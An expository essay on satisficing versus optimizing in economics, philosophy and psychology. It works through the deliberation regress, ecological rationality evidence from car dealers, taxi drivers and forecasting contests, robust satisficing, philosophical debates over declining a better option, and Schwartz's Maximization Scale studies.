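Lipman's proof shows that economists can assume a person is too limited to find the best action and still model her as choosing the best decision procedure, so long as "best" means best as she sees it. Those two assumptions had seemed inconsistent. The proof doesn't show how to construct the list, or how her view of the problem depends on the problem itself. Lipman notes that even changing the order of the options in a table could affect her view. If the table has 45,000 strategies and the second is better than the first in every case, she will probably notice, but she may not if the better one is in row 20,000.

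The proof doesn't help the person making the decision, because only the economist goes through the transfinite sequence. Her view of her options may be badly wrong, and she can't remove all her uncertainty, because no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself.

It also falls short of a derivation from costs. Suppose the house seller takes $15,000 because thinking about the price any longer looks like a waste of time, when a friend would have told her for free to hold out for $18,300. She is optimizing in Lipman's sense, because she took the option that looked best to her, but her acceptance price isn't the best policy given the actual offers and costs. Without separate evidence of how her options looked to her, an economist can describe any choice she makes as the one that looked best.

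Lipman defends the assumption by saying that we can't hope to predict behaviour based purely on whim. But Simon's seller doesn't act on whim, and she doesn't pick the best-looking option either, since she may never compare the offer she takes with the option of thinking longer.

### Where to stop

Conlisk recommends that economists study P, the problem of finding the perfect decision, and F(P), the problem of choosing how much effort to put into getting close to it. He recommends ignoring the later questions, at least for now, because they seem too convoluted to be useful. In Conlisk's model, a person begins with a rule of thumb that takes no effort and moves unsteadily towards the perfect decision as she puts in more effort. She stops when the expected benefit of a little more effort no longer justifies that effort. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called such a decision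 "optimally imperfect" in 1964.

Conlisk points out that F(P) is often harder than P, so it's odd to assume that someone who can't solve P can solve F(P). She might learn the right amount of effort by practice if she met many similar problems. An estate agent who prices two hundred houses a year could discover that a second hour on each one rarely changes the price, but someone who sells a house once in twenty years can't. Even for the estate agent, the houses would have to stay hard enough to price that thinking still took effort, and similar enough that the same amount of thought was right for all of them. Conlisk calls these conditions delicate, and says without them the assumption of optimal effort may be no more than a convenient compromise.

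The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that a person should stop deliberating at some level and satisfice. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, objects that satisficing doesn't end the regress, because the person still needs an aspiration level, an order in which to look at the options, and a way to adjust the level. People often deliberate about all of these, but they don't have to. A seller who adopts the price of the house next door as her aspiration level has stopped deliberating. Thorstad is right that nothing guarantees her figure is good, so Elster's suggestion explains how she can reach a decision but not why the decision is rational.

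Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. Suppose a traveller books the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, and has three stars and breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room six miles away and ends up in a barely acceptable one. Thorstad thinks her method may be the best available, because it saves so much effort, but the booking is still a mistake, because she could have booked a better room. She faces one problem about which room to book and another about how to choose a room, and perhaps one or two more above those. Each has its own best answer, so no single solution has to cover every level.

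Thorstad also doubts that people actually face anything like Lipman's transfinite problem, because each extra level is harder to think about and soon brings little benefit. At the levels people do face, they may respond to a feeling that their thinking is going badly, without forming any theory of how they ought to think. This makes the regress much less threatening, although the levels are less separate in practice than in the theory, because an hour the traveller spends choosing a method leaves her an hour less to look at rooms.

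A theorist can deal with the regress by comparing complete procedures. Computer scientists call a program bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. This comparison of whole programs includes all the resources each program uses to decide what to do. We can compare the seller's options in the same way. She nets $17,300 if she copies the neighbour's price and $16,800 if she hires the $1,500 consultant. If she first pays another adviser $200 to find out whether the consultant is worth hiring, the adviser says no, so she copies the neighbour's price and nets $17,100.

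Copying is the best of these procedures for the seller, and would be even if she had never heard of the consultant. The theorist needs to know the offers and the costs to work this out, but that work isn't one of the seller's costs, so it doesn't start a regress for her. If these are her only options, derivation from costs holds for her $15,000 once we count the cost of thinking, although it failed when the calculation was free. The process claim is still false of her, because she only asked what the house next door had sold for.

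## Satisficing when the optimum cannot be calculated

A theorist could show that copying the neighbour was the seller's best procedure because the example stated which offers she could expect and what advice would cost. In many real decisions nobody, including the theorist, has that information. Artinger and colleagues treat these decisions as a separate class of problem. Because nobody can calculate the optimum in these problems, nobody can derive a good-enough rule from it.

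### Risk, ambiguity, intractability and uncertainty

Savage described a decision as a complete list of the ways the world might turn out and what each action would lead to in each case. Artinger and colleagues classify decisions by how much of this information the agent has.

| Kind of problem | What the agent knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Every possible outcome and its probability | A roulette wheel |
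| Ambiguity | Every possible outcome, but not the probabilities | Drawing from an urn of 100 balls, some red and some black, in unknown proportions |
| Intractability | What could happen, but with too many possibilities for anyone to find the best action | Chess |
| Uncertainty | Only some of the possible outcomes, because nobody can foresee the rest | Planning a picnic |

Chess has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, too many for any player or computer to work through, but the rules determine what can happen in each one. A best move therefore exists even if nobody can find it. A player's rule of thumb might also happen to be the best one that the player could use, given the time and effort that calculating takes. In that case, the player's satisficing would reduce to optimization, although nobody could confirm it.

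Under uncertainty, the house seller can't begin the calculation, because she needs a list of every possible offer to work out her reservation value. Suppose waiting another week costs her $500, and she adds an entry for "something I haven't thought of" with a 10 percent chance of happening if she waits. If the event would gain her $5,000, the entry covers the cost of waiting, but if it would lose her $5,000, the entry doubles that cost. She can't tell which figure to use without knowing what the event is.

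Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, discuss a high-school senior choosing a college. If pushed, she could put a number on how likely she was to love biology at Swarthmore and act on it, but they doubt that the number would mean anything. They also admit that the boundary between decisions like hers and those with meaningful probabilities is blurred, since even a throw of the dice depends on irregularities in the table. How many decisions count as uncertain in this sense is therefore open to argument.

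Researchers who can't calculate the best action can still compare rules. Artinger and colleagues call a rule *ecologically rational* to the degree that it suits the environment where people use it, as measured by a result such as profit or forecast accuracy. Simon's foraging creature was an early example, since its simple rule kept it alive only where food was common enough.

### Car dealers and taxi drivers

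Artinger and Gigerenzer studied prices in the online used-car market. Virtually every dealer started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. An equilibrium model by the economist Hal Varian fits the average and spread of prices in this market. It doesn't predict how the price of a particular car changes over time, but the dealers' rule does.

Dealers in densely populated areas with many competitors waited less time before each price cut. An optimizer would probably do the same, because a week without a sale is stronger evidence that a car's price is too high in a busy market than in a quiet one. But the survey does not include a calculation of the best waiting time, so the shorter waits show only that the dealers adjusted in a sensible direction.

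The dealers' rule also produces what Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox", in which two nearly identical cars at one dealership have different prices because one has been there longer. This is harder to explain as optimal learning, because a dealer who was learning about demand would take the unsold car as evidence of weak demand for its twin and cut both prices, unless he suspected that something was wrong with the older car.

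A second case is how taxi drivers decide when to stop work. Camerer and colleagues suggested in 1997 that New York drivers go home once they have earned a target income for the day. If drivers can tell a good day from a bad one, this is a mistake, because they stop early on the days when work pays best. But Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs found in 2020 that drivers' hourly earnings were barely predictable. They then tested how well two utility models and four satisficing rules predicted when drivers ended their shifts. For the vast majority of drivers, a rule of stopping after a fixed number of hours or a fixed income predicted this best.

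The drivers with fixed hours may also be optimizing. If average pay for the next hour is always the same, and a driver gets steadily more tired, the best time to stop is after the same number of hours every day. It is harder to explain the drivers who stop at a fixed income this way. They work longest on days when they have earned least per hour, although they can expect no more from the next hour on those days. That makes sense only if they need a certain sum each day.

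### Forecasting contests

Simple rules have done surprisingly well in forecasting contests, where researchers fit several models to part of a dataset and compare how well each predicts the rest.

Many marketing managers use one such rule, the hiatus rule, to predict which past customers will buy again. They assume that a customer who has bought something within a certain number of days will come back and that anyone else won't. Wübben and von Wangenheim set out in 2008 to show that a standard statistical model was better, but in data from three industries the hiatus rule predicted equally well or better. In 2018, Artinger and three co-authors compared it with other methods on 60 datasets from many fields, and it was the best single method. It was more accurate than logistic regression and random forests (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees), even though both also used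 how often events had occurred and whatever else the data contained.

Take-the-best is a rule for deciding which of two options scores higher on something unknown, such as the price of a house. Someone using it checks the known facts one at a time, starting with the one that has most often pointed to the right answer, and chooses based on the first fact that differs between the options. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with multiple regression, which weighs all the facts together, on 20 datasets ranging from school dropout rates to property prices. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones.

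Studies in business and banking found similar results. Åstebro and Elhedhli sorted early-stage ventures by counting their good and bad features, and were right 83 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a linear model. Aikman and colleagues built a short decision tree for the Bank of England that classifies a bank using at most three questions. If the bank's leverage ratio is below 4.1 percent, the tree classifies it as vulnerable without further questions. The tree identified vulnerable banks better than a standard regression model did.

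Using these rules isn't satisficing in the narrow sense, because someone who uses them isn't looking for an acceptable option. Artinger and colleagues count them as satisficing because they use a threshold to decide when to stop gathering information. The contests are therefore evidence that people can sometimes safely stop gathering facts early, which is not quite the same as evidence for accepting the first good-enough offer.

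### Why ignoring information can help

Saving time and effort can't explain these results, since the contests scored only accuracy. Artinger and colleagues explain them by dividing the average squared error of a forecast into three parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average forecast is from the truth. Variance is how much its forecasts would change with a different sample. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

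Suppose a dealer wants to know what a certain model of car sells for on average. The true figure is $10,600, but individual sales vary around it with a standard deviation of $2,000. The dealer could use the average for all similar cars in town, which is $10,000, based on hundreds of sales. This estimate has almost no variance, but it is biased, because it is always $600 too low. The dealer could instead average past sales of that exact model. This estimate has no bias, but its typical error is $2,000 divided by the square root of the number of sales. With four sales, the typical error is $1,000, so the dealer does better to use the average for all similar cars. With 12 or more, the typical error is below $600, so the dealer does better to use the average for that model.

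A regression has the same problem many times over because it must estimate a weight for every fact from one sample. Some simple rules avoid this without adding any bias. If three yes-or-no facts deserve weights of 5, 3 and 1, the first outweighs the other two combined, so when two options differ on the first fact, using it alone always leads to the same choice as weighing all three correctly. Şimşek found in 2013 that many real datasets come close to this. In half of the 51 she examined, choosing by the first fact that differed gave the same answer as a linear model in 90 percent of comparisons.

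Estimation error also explains when the simple rules should do worse. Across 63 datasets, Şimşek and Buckmann found that the rules' advantage disappears as the sample grows. The sample may have to be very large, though. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared standard investment models with dividing money equally among the assets. With 25 assets, the basic optimizing model would need about 250 years of share prices to do better than equal division. Artinger and colleagues point out that equal division is not a satisficing rule, but the comparison shows how much estimation error can harm an optimizing model's performance.

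Much of this evidence comes from researchers who favour simple rules. Gigerenzer helped to devise take-the-best and took part in several of the contests, though Wübben and von Wangenheim had expected the opposite of what they found. A more basic problem is that the contests don't involve uncertainty as Artinger and colleagues define it. A customer either buys again or doesn't, so the researchers could list every outcome. The argument from estimation error also assumes that new cases come from the same stable population as the old ones, which Artinger and colleagues acknowledge as an important caveat. The contests show that simple rules can work well when data are scarce, but they are much weaker evidence about decisions in which something unforeseen may happen.

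An economist might add that choosing between the two ways of pricing a car is itself an optimization problem, in which the dealer should pick the method with the smaller expected error. Artinger and colleagues reply that calculating the bias requires knowing the truth. The dealer would need to know that the model sells for $10,600 on average, and then there would be nothing left to estimate. The dealer could still test both methods on last year's sales and keep the more accurate one, but a method that wasn't tested might be better.

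### Rules shaped by experience and competition

A defender of optimization can argue that experience or competition has already led people to the best rules, so that those who follow them are optimizing without knowing it. Dealers, drivers and marketing managers have had years of practice, and firms with bad enough rules go bankrupt. The economist Armen Alchian applied the idea of natural selection to firms in 1950. In a passage quoted in *Special Issue Introduction: Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, he wrote that economists can predict which firms will survive without assuming that any of them knows its own costs and demand. Friedman used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. Some experiments support the general idea. According to Artinger and colleagues, people who practise a search problem come close to the optimal stopping rule.

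Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral dissertation. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls building simple models of an industry in which firms compete and evolve. Whether selection favoured profit maximization in these models depended on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned. In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971), firms look for a new routine only when the results of their current one fall below an aspiration level, so they can keep a mediocre routine for years if nothing forces them to search.

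Simon observed in his Nobel lecture that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible ones. This distinction matters most where competition is weak, because if rivals pushed prices down until only the most efficient firms could break even, a firm would have to maximize to survive.

Even strong competition can only spread rules that some people already use. Suppose half the estate agents in the seller's town tell clients to hold out for $15,000 and the other half recommend $22,000. With the offers and the $500 search cost of the earlier example, the first group's clients net more on average ($17,300, against $16,000), so sellers hear about the difference and the agents who recommend $22,000 go out of business. The best acceptance price, $18,300, doesn't spread because nobody recommended it. Now suppose a website cuts the cost of each offer to $5. The surviving $15,000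 rule nets about $19,000, while the eliminated $22,000 rule would net about $25,900.

Given enough time, some agent might try a higher price and take over the market. Simon noted that several theories of the firm similarly predict that firms would approach maximum profit if conditions stayed the same for long enough. But these theories generally assume that conditions change too much for firms to get there. In a simulation that Ulrich Witt published in 1986, firms that maximized expected profit competed with firms that satisficed and firms that repeated whatever had worked. Which kind survived depended heavily on the starting conditions, and the maximizers did not consistently win.

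Learning can also stop short of the optimum when conditions don't change. In *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*, Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2011) analysed agents whose aspirations are part of the model. They found that satisficing can lead to optimal behaviour in the long run in one class of problems, but only to sensible behaviour in the rest. Suppose, for example, that a shopkeeper has two suppliers and switches whenever a delivery is late. If one supplier is never late, she will eventually try it and stay with it. If one is on time 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, she will leave the better one whenever it is late. In the long run she uses the better one for two thirds of her orders, and 73 percent of her deliveries arrive on time, instead of the 80 percent she would get by always using it.

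Experience and competition may therefore produce an optimal rule, but an economist has to show this for each rule and can't infer it from the rule's survival. Where they do produce one, this supports derivation from costs but not the process claim, since people can inherit a good rule without calculating anything.

### Robust satisficing

Schwartz and colleagues propose *robust satisficing* as a way to choose under uncertainty. The agent first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that would still deliver it under the widest range of errors in her estimates. The method comes from Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory, which researchers have used in fields from wildlife conservation to engineering.

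Suppose the house seller needs $15,000. One buyer offers shares in his company that are worth $20,000 at today's price. Another offers $8,000 in cash and $10,000 worth of the same shares. She has no idea how far the share price might fall. The first offer is still enough if the shares lose up to 25 percent of their value, and the second if they lose up to 30 percent. A robust satisficer takes the second, although it is worth $2,000 less at today's price.

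If she needed $17,000, the first offer would still be enough after a 15 percent fall in the shares, and the second after a fall of only 10 percent, so she would take the first. The max-min rule would pick the second offer in both cases, because it leaves her with $8,000 if the shares become worthless. With robust satisficing, her choice depends on how much she needs, and she doesn't have to know the worst that could happen.

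Simon recommended satisficing to people who can't gather or process enough information. Schwartz and colleagues recommend robust satisficing even to someone with unlimited computing power, because some probabilities can't be specified no matter how much one computes. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the time or effort that searching and deliberating take. But they concede that the agent is "still trying to maximize something", namely her confidence that the outcome will be good enough.

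They resist calling this utility maximization. They argue that utility measures how good an outcome is, while confidence is something the agent has before the outcome, and "you can deposit cash in the bank, but not confidence". If a critic adds robustness to the utility function, they reply that the new function also rests on estimates that may be wrong, so the agent should ask how robust her choice is to those errors too. They deny that this starts a regress, because she can stop once she has built the best model she can and checked how wrong it could be, though this requires her to be willing to judge what she knows and what she doesn't.

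In the example, though, the seller's choice is easy to redescribe as optimization. Any fall in the share price that leaves the first offer worth at least $15,000 also leaves the second worth at least that much. The second is therefore at least as likely to be enough, whatever the probabilities are. The seller acts exactly like someone who maximizes the chance of reaching her target, although she doesn't need to know what that chance is. Schwartz and colleagues themselves say that, under certain conditions, making a choice more robust is equivalent to making a satisfactory outcome more probable.

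The equivalence can fail when the options are vulnerable to different errors. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one. They say that Brown is more robust because it can lose more of them and still suit her, and that this involves no judgment of probability. But suppose all three at Brown are about to retire and the one at Swarthmore has just arrived. Brown can still lose more biologists, yet it would be odd to feel more confident about going there. To avoid this, the student has to judge which departures are more likely, which reintroduces some of the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid.

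Robust satisficing is also a kind of maximizing in the ordinary sense, because the student has to compare all the colleges and choose one that is at least as robust as any other. She would be satisficing in Simon's sense if she accepted the first college that could lose two biologists and still suit her, without checking whether another could lose three.

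## Turning down a better option that costs nothing

In every case so far, the seller could do better only by giving something up, such as the money for another week's upkeep or a consultant's fee. Suppose instead that two buyers make firm offers at the same time, one of $15,500 and the other of $17,000, on otherwise identical terms. She agrees that $17,000 would be better for her, but she only wanted $15,000, so she sells for $15,500.

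No account based on costs can justify turning down the $17,000 offer. Finding, evaluating and accepting an offer costs the same for both, so the $17,000 offer is still better once those costs are counted. Her reservation value makes no difference, because she isn't deciding whether to search for another offer. Thinking longer wouldn't help either, since she already knows which offer is better.

Simon's seller would also take the higher of two simultaneous offers. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, quotes Simon's similar remark from 1959 that a firm with several options above its aspiration level "will choose the best of those known to be available".

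Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, calls a situation transparent if the agent knows exactly what the options are and how they rank. If the better option in such a situation costs nothing extra, someone who satisfices only to save time or effort will choose it, as a maximizer would. Cost-based accounts can't explain a stronger kind of satisficer, who may still take the lesser option. *Acting and satisficing*, by Tenenbaum, notes that defenders of satisficing generally claim only that taking the lesser option is not irrational. A seller who takes the $17,000 today could therefore still be a satisficer of this stronger kind.

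### Slote's contented seller

The American philosopher Michael Slote defended the stronger kind of satisficing in his 1985 lectures and his 1989 book, *Beyond Optimizing*. He argued that people who care only about their own good can rationally choose less than the best for themselves, and that many of us often do.

One of Slote's examples is an office worker in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full, with a refrigerator of free snacks beside the desk. The worker would enjoy a snack and isn't on a diet or too busy, but doesn't take one. Slote admits that a snack is so trivial that the worker may not think of skipping it as missing something good. He therefore adds a fairy tale in which someone with a single wish asks for enough money to live comfortably, although a larger fortune would make him better off.

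If the fairy sets no limit on the wish, there is no best sum to ask for, so even a maximizer has to settle for less than was available. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting one more day is always worthwhile. Drinking it on any given day means turning down a better option, but never drinking it would be worse. Schmidtz thinks it is rational to pick some day, such as New Year's Eve, and drink the wine. That doesn't show that it is rational to choose a lesser option when there is a best one.

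Slote's house seller has received a firm bid that he considers good enough. The buyer thinks the seller is out of town and expects no answer for several days. The seller's agent advises him to wait in case a better bid comes in, but he accepts at once because he has no interest in finding out whether he could do better. Suppose the bid is $15,500 and there is a one in ten chance of a $17,000 bid before he has to answer. Waiting would then gain him $150 on average and could not leave him with less.

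But Slote does not think this seller should refuse a higher bid he already has. Two other philosophers, Alan Donagan and Jonathan Glover, had suggested that a moderate person might turn down a firm offer of $90,000 for a firm offer of $80,000. Slote replies that nothing need stop the seller from taking the $90,000. He says that holding out for more can seem like "grubbing" but accepting more does not, and that the seller can never be sure he won't need the extra $10,000.

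This weakens the example, because if the seller dislikes grubbing, waiting costs him something, and a cost-based account can explain why he accepts the first bid but would take the higher of two. Slote could say that the seller objects to grubbing without suffering from it, but then the seller would have a reason against waiting besides the bid being good enough. Schmidtz also doubts that our intuitions about the example are reliable. In real housing markets, people who turn down satisfactory offers risk losing them, so we may approve of the quick sale because we are used to that risk, even though the example involves no such risk.

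### A reason for the lesser option

Philip Pettit objected in 1984 that Slote's moderate person has a reason to choose the lesser option, because it is good enough, but no reason to choose it *over* the better one. Schmidtz makes the same point about a seller with simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000. She can't justify taking the $200,000 by saying it is satisfactory, because the $210,000 is satisfactory too, and whatever makes it better is a reason to take it.

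Slote first replies that people don't always need a reason to prefer what they choose. He recalls reading that Arthur Balfour, a British prime minister, once spent twenty minutes trying to decide whether to take the left or right staircase up to a party. Balfour could rationally have picked either one without a reason to prefer it. But the staircases were equally good, whereas one of the two offers is better.

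Slote's other reply is that the moderate person does have a reason to decline the better option, since it is much more than she needs. He gives the example of someone who can take one or two free copies of the morning paper. Many people would take one, even if a second were easy to carry and nobody else would go without. Lack of need seems to be a reason here, although it doesn't affect anyone's well-being. A critic could say that lack of need matters only when the options are otherwise equally good. Slote finds that implausible, because a consideration that counts at all should sometimes outweigh a gain in well-being.

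The newspaper case is convincing, but it does little to justify refusing the higher offer, because a second copy is useless, whereas the seller agrees that another $1,500 would make her better off. Slote also suggests that people who are already content can have a reason to stay as they are. That might explain the untouched snack, but not the choice between two offers, because accepting either one changes the seller's situation.

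If lack of need does outweigh the extra money, the seller is doing what her reasons favour on balance. Tucker calls such a person a *motivated submaximizer*, someone who wants as much of a good as possible but takes less because of a competing consideration. A seller who turns down $17,000 because she has promised the house to the $15,500 buyer is an example. Tucker reserves "satisficing" for someone whose ultimate aim is only to have enough, and who takes the lesser option because it achieves that aim. By this definition, even *Beyond Optimizing* doesn't defend satisficing, because Slote's moderate person chooses the best when other things are equal.

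Tucker defends the stricter kind by distinguishing reasons that *require* a choice from reasons that merely *justify* it. Suppose someone can have either 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one. The 9 million units justify choosing either option, since both contain them. On the view Tucker describes, the extra unit justifies choosing the larger amount but does not require it, because the smaller amount is enough for a flourishing life. If the smaller amount were not enough, the person would have to choose the better option unless there was a reason against it.

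This answers Pettit, whose objection assumes that one may decline a better option only if something counts against it. Tucker points out that critics have mostly taken this for granted, but finds no good argument that satisficing of this kind is ever appropriate, and calls the result a stalemate. The view also has the awkward consequence that a seller who would flourish on either price could turn down $1 million for $15,500, even though nothing counts against the million.

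### Satisficing for the sake of a whole life

Schmidtz accepts satisficing as a way to pursue one goal among many. A person looking for a house also has a job, a family and her health to think about. She might look for the best house she can find within a month, or take the first one that meets her requirements. Either policy keeps the search from taking time she needs for other things. Schmidtz calls the best result for one part of life a *local* optimum and the best result for life as a whole a *global* optimum. Someone who seeks the global optimum will satisfice locally much of the time.

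Schmidtz nevertheless denies that satisficing reduces to optimizing. Suppose one diner in a cafeteria takes the first satisfactory meal, while another stops looking when going on isn't worth the effort. They may end up with the same meal, but they need different information to decide when to stop. Schmidtz therefore rejects the process claim described earlier, but says that satisficing can be rational only if it serves some larger purpose. Turning down the $17,000 would serve no such purpose, so Schmidtz's satisficer accepts it.

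Tenenbaum illustrates the difference with two ice creams that are equally expensive and equally fattening. Nobody would choose the worse one. But someone who has just bought it, and sees a delivery of the better one on the way out of the shop, can reasonably decide not to go back and exchange it.

Byron's *Introduction* to a 2004 collection of essays on satisficing illustrates the problem with a choice between two bottles of wine. If someone prefers the Zinfandel to the Shiraz when she chooses, that preference presumably already reflects all her reasons, including any wish for a change. It is then hard to see how the Shiraz being satisfactory could make it rational to open it instead.

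Byron argued in a 1998 article that satisficing can't be an independent standard within an instrumental theory of rationality, which judges choices only as means to the agent's ends. Tucker notes that Byron does accept choosing a lesser option as a means to optimizing some other good. The house seller's case illustrates the difficulty. If her end is to get as much money as possible, $15,500 serves it less well than $17,000. If her end is only to get at least $15,000, both offers achieve it completely, so neither is a better means to it. She can turn down a better option only if something besides her end makes it better.

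In the *Introduction*, Byron describes one way out, which is to think of rationality as a set of duties. Just as morality requires some acts and leaves heroic ones optional, rationality might require us to do well enough for ourselves and leave doing better optional. This would allow choosing the Shiraz, but defenders of the view would have to say what the duties are and why they require no more.

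### Why morality may be different

Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, says that none of the usual examples seemed to be a case of rational satisficing. They always looked like something a maximizer could accommodate. In one, Hannah decides to accept the first bid above $200,000 because she can't wait indefinitely for a better one.

Dreier argues that satisficing needs a conception of what is good that doesn't depend on what one should aim at, and that rational satisficing can't provide one. The main argument draws on the foundations of decision theory. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, for example, an option has a higher utility only in the sense that the agent prefers it. If preferring an option means being disposed to choose it, then a seller who calmly takes $15,500 over $17,000 doesn't prefer the $17,000, and the theory can't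 describe her as turning down an option that is better by her own standards.

According to Dreier, satisficing remains defensible in ethics because ordinary morality recognizes *supererogation*, or doing more than duty requires. Running into a burning building to save a stranger is better than calling the fire brigade, but most people think that calling would have been enough. We can therefore call one act morally better without implying that everyone must choose it.

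The rescuer, however, risks her life, so her better option requires a sacrifice. Suppose instead that a donor can press one button to feed ten families or another to feed twenty, with no sacrifice either way. Choosing ten is much harder to excuse. Slote thinks that ordinary morality sometimes allows people to do the lesser good even when the greater good would require no sacrifice. Tucker quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley's complaint that such a choice is "completely gratuitous". Cases of supererogation show that the best act isn't always required, but they don't show that this is so when the best act involves no sacrifice.

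### Maximizing moderation instead

A defender of maximizing can reply that the seller who takes $15,500 is maximizing something other than money. Perhaps she wants to live moderately, and the lower price suits her better. Schmidtz allows that people can want moderation for its own sake, but points out that moderate people are not necessarily satisficers. Someone with modest wants may try hard to get exactly what she wants, while someone who would be satisfied only with being a millionaire by thirty is a satisficer with immoderate wants.

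Slote compares the reply to an old argument that everyone is selfish. A person who dies to save others acts on a strong preference for them to live, but it would be absurd to conclude that she was seeking her own greatest good. Similarly, a person who turns down wealth because she prefers a simpler life may know that the wealth would have made her better off. The comparison shows that acting on one's strongest preference is different from maximizing one's own well-being, but it leaves open whether the seller is maximizing something else.

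A choice can count against the reply only if the reply is specific enough. If the seller values moderation more than extra money, she should take the lowest acceptable offer every time. Faced with $15,500, $16,000 and $17,000, she should take the $15,500, even if that buyer's paperwork is slightly more trouble. If she takes the $17,000 the next time she gets such offers, and nothing else about her situation has changed, she wasn't maximizing moderation.

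She might instead be indifferent between all offers above $15,000. Her choices alone couldn't rule that out, but we could ask how she would feel if the $15,500 buyer raised his bid to $17,000 before signing. Someone devoted to moderation would be sorry, while an indifferent seller wouldn't care. If she says the higher bid is better for her, and would urge her sister in the same position to take it, we have some evidence that she sees it as better and is content without it.

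A defender could still say that she maximizes a preference for whatever she feels like doing at that moment. But that preference would fit any sale she made, as would the function that assigns 1 to whatever option is chosen.

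## People who maximize and people who satisfice

Slote's contented seller accepts a good bid because he has no interest in finding out whether he could do better. Psychologists have tried to measure how far real people share this attitude, and whether it makes them happier. Simon had described satisficing as something everyone does, because nobody can examine every option. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) suggested that people also differ in their goals, with some ("maximizers") wanting the best option and others ("satisficers") wanting one that is good enough. Schwartz later helped to propose robust satisficing.

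Schwartz and his co-authors expected maximizers to be less happy than satisficers, especially when they have a lot to choose from. If thirty buyers are interested in a house, a seller who wants the best offer can't be sure she has it until she has heard from all thirty. If she stops earlier, she may keep wondering about the rest. She may also blame herself for a disappointing price, because with so many buyers she feels she should have found a better one. A seller who only wants $15,000 can ignore everyone who calls after she gets it.

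### The Maximization Scale

To tell maximizers from satisficers, Schwartz and colleagues wrote 33 statements about maximizing and nine about regret, then dropped those that fitted poorly with the rest. Thirteen statements about maximizing remained. People rate each from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), and their average rating is their score on the Maximization Scale.

Some of the statements are about standards, such as "I never settle for second best." Others describe habits, such as changing the radio station in case something better is on, or looking for a better job no matter how satisfying the current one is. Several describe trouble with choosing, such as "Renting videos is really difficult. I'm always struggling to pick the best one." Five statements about regret make up a separate scale.

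In total, 1,747 people in seven groups answered both sets of statements. Four of the groups were students at universities in the United States and Canada. The other three groups were 752 health-care workers (mostly nurses) at a seminar, 220 people at a railway station, and 120 people waiting at a courthouse to hear whether they would serve on a jury.

People with higher maximizing scores reported more regret (a correlation of 0.52), more depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so maximizing scores account for about 12 percent of the variation in depression and 6 percent of the variation in happiness. The correlation with happiness ranged from −0.10 among 401 Canadian students to −0.34 among 72 students at Swarthmore College. It was negative in all six groups asked about happiness, so chance is an unlikely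 explanation. Maximizers also reported less optimism, life satisfaction and self-esteem in the groups asked about them.

Regret is more likely than perfectionism to explain why maximizers are less happy. At the railway station, maximizers were somewhat more perfectionist than other people, but perfectionists were no less happy than anyone else. The correlation between maximizing and happiness was −0.25 overall, but only about −0.08 among people with the same level of regret. Schwartz and colleagues took this as a sign that maximizers are less happy partly because they regret more, but they were cautious because regret and unhappiness are themselves closely related.

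The scores seem to measure something fairly lasting. When 102 students took the test four times in nine months, their first scores correlated with their later ones at between 0.73 and 0.82.

### Shopping and bargaining

High scorers say they search more, but the difference is small. The 401 Canadian students each recalled a recent purchase that cost either about $5 or about $500. Maximizers remembered considering more products and taking longer to decide, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.18. They also thought more about what they might have bought instead. They didn't spend more than the satisficers, and they were less happy with what they bought.

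Schwartz and colleagues also had 84 Swarthmore students play a bargaining game against a computer. In each round, the student had between $8 and $15 and offered the computer a share. If the computer accepted, the student kept the rest, and if it refused, the student got nothing. In one version, the student learned after each round the lowest offer the computer would have accepted. Schwartz and colleagues expected maximizers to dread finding out that they had offered too much, and so to offer less in this version. Maximizers did offer less, with 48 percent of their offers below half the money, compared with 36 percent in the ordinary version. Among satisficers, the share of such offers fell slightly, from 39 percent in the ordinary version to 32 percent.

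The lower offers probably cost the maximizers money. The computer's minimum varied between 13 and 57 percent of the sum. If the minimums were evenly spread over that range, a student with $10 who offered $5 would succeed 84 percent of the time and keep $4.20 on average. A student who offered $4 would succeed 61 percent of the time and keep $3.68 on average. Maximizers also found the game less satisfying, and the difference appeared mainly in the rounds where the computer accepted their offers.

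### Better pay, less satisfaction

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed students through a choice that mattered much more to them, finding a job. In November 2001, as the search began, 548 final-year students at 11 colleges and universities rated 11 statements from the Maximization Scale. About 70 percent of them answered more questions in February, when they were applying and interviewing, and 56 percent did in May, when they were accepting offers.

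The researchers split the students into maximizers and satisficers at the median score. The maximizers' starting salaries averaged $44,515, which was 20 percent more than the satisficers' $37,085. Yet the maximizers were less satisfied with the jobs they had accepted, averaging 7.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.6 for the satisficers. They also felt more pessimistic, anxious and overwhelmed in all three surveys.

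Better qualifications don't seem to explain the pay gap. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the students' grades, subject, age and sex, and for the rank of their university. Maximizers also didn't get significantly more interviews or offers. Part of the gap was associated with how much students relied on outside sources, such as career services, company rankings, family advice and comparisons with classmates. These may have led maximizers to employers that pay well.

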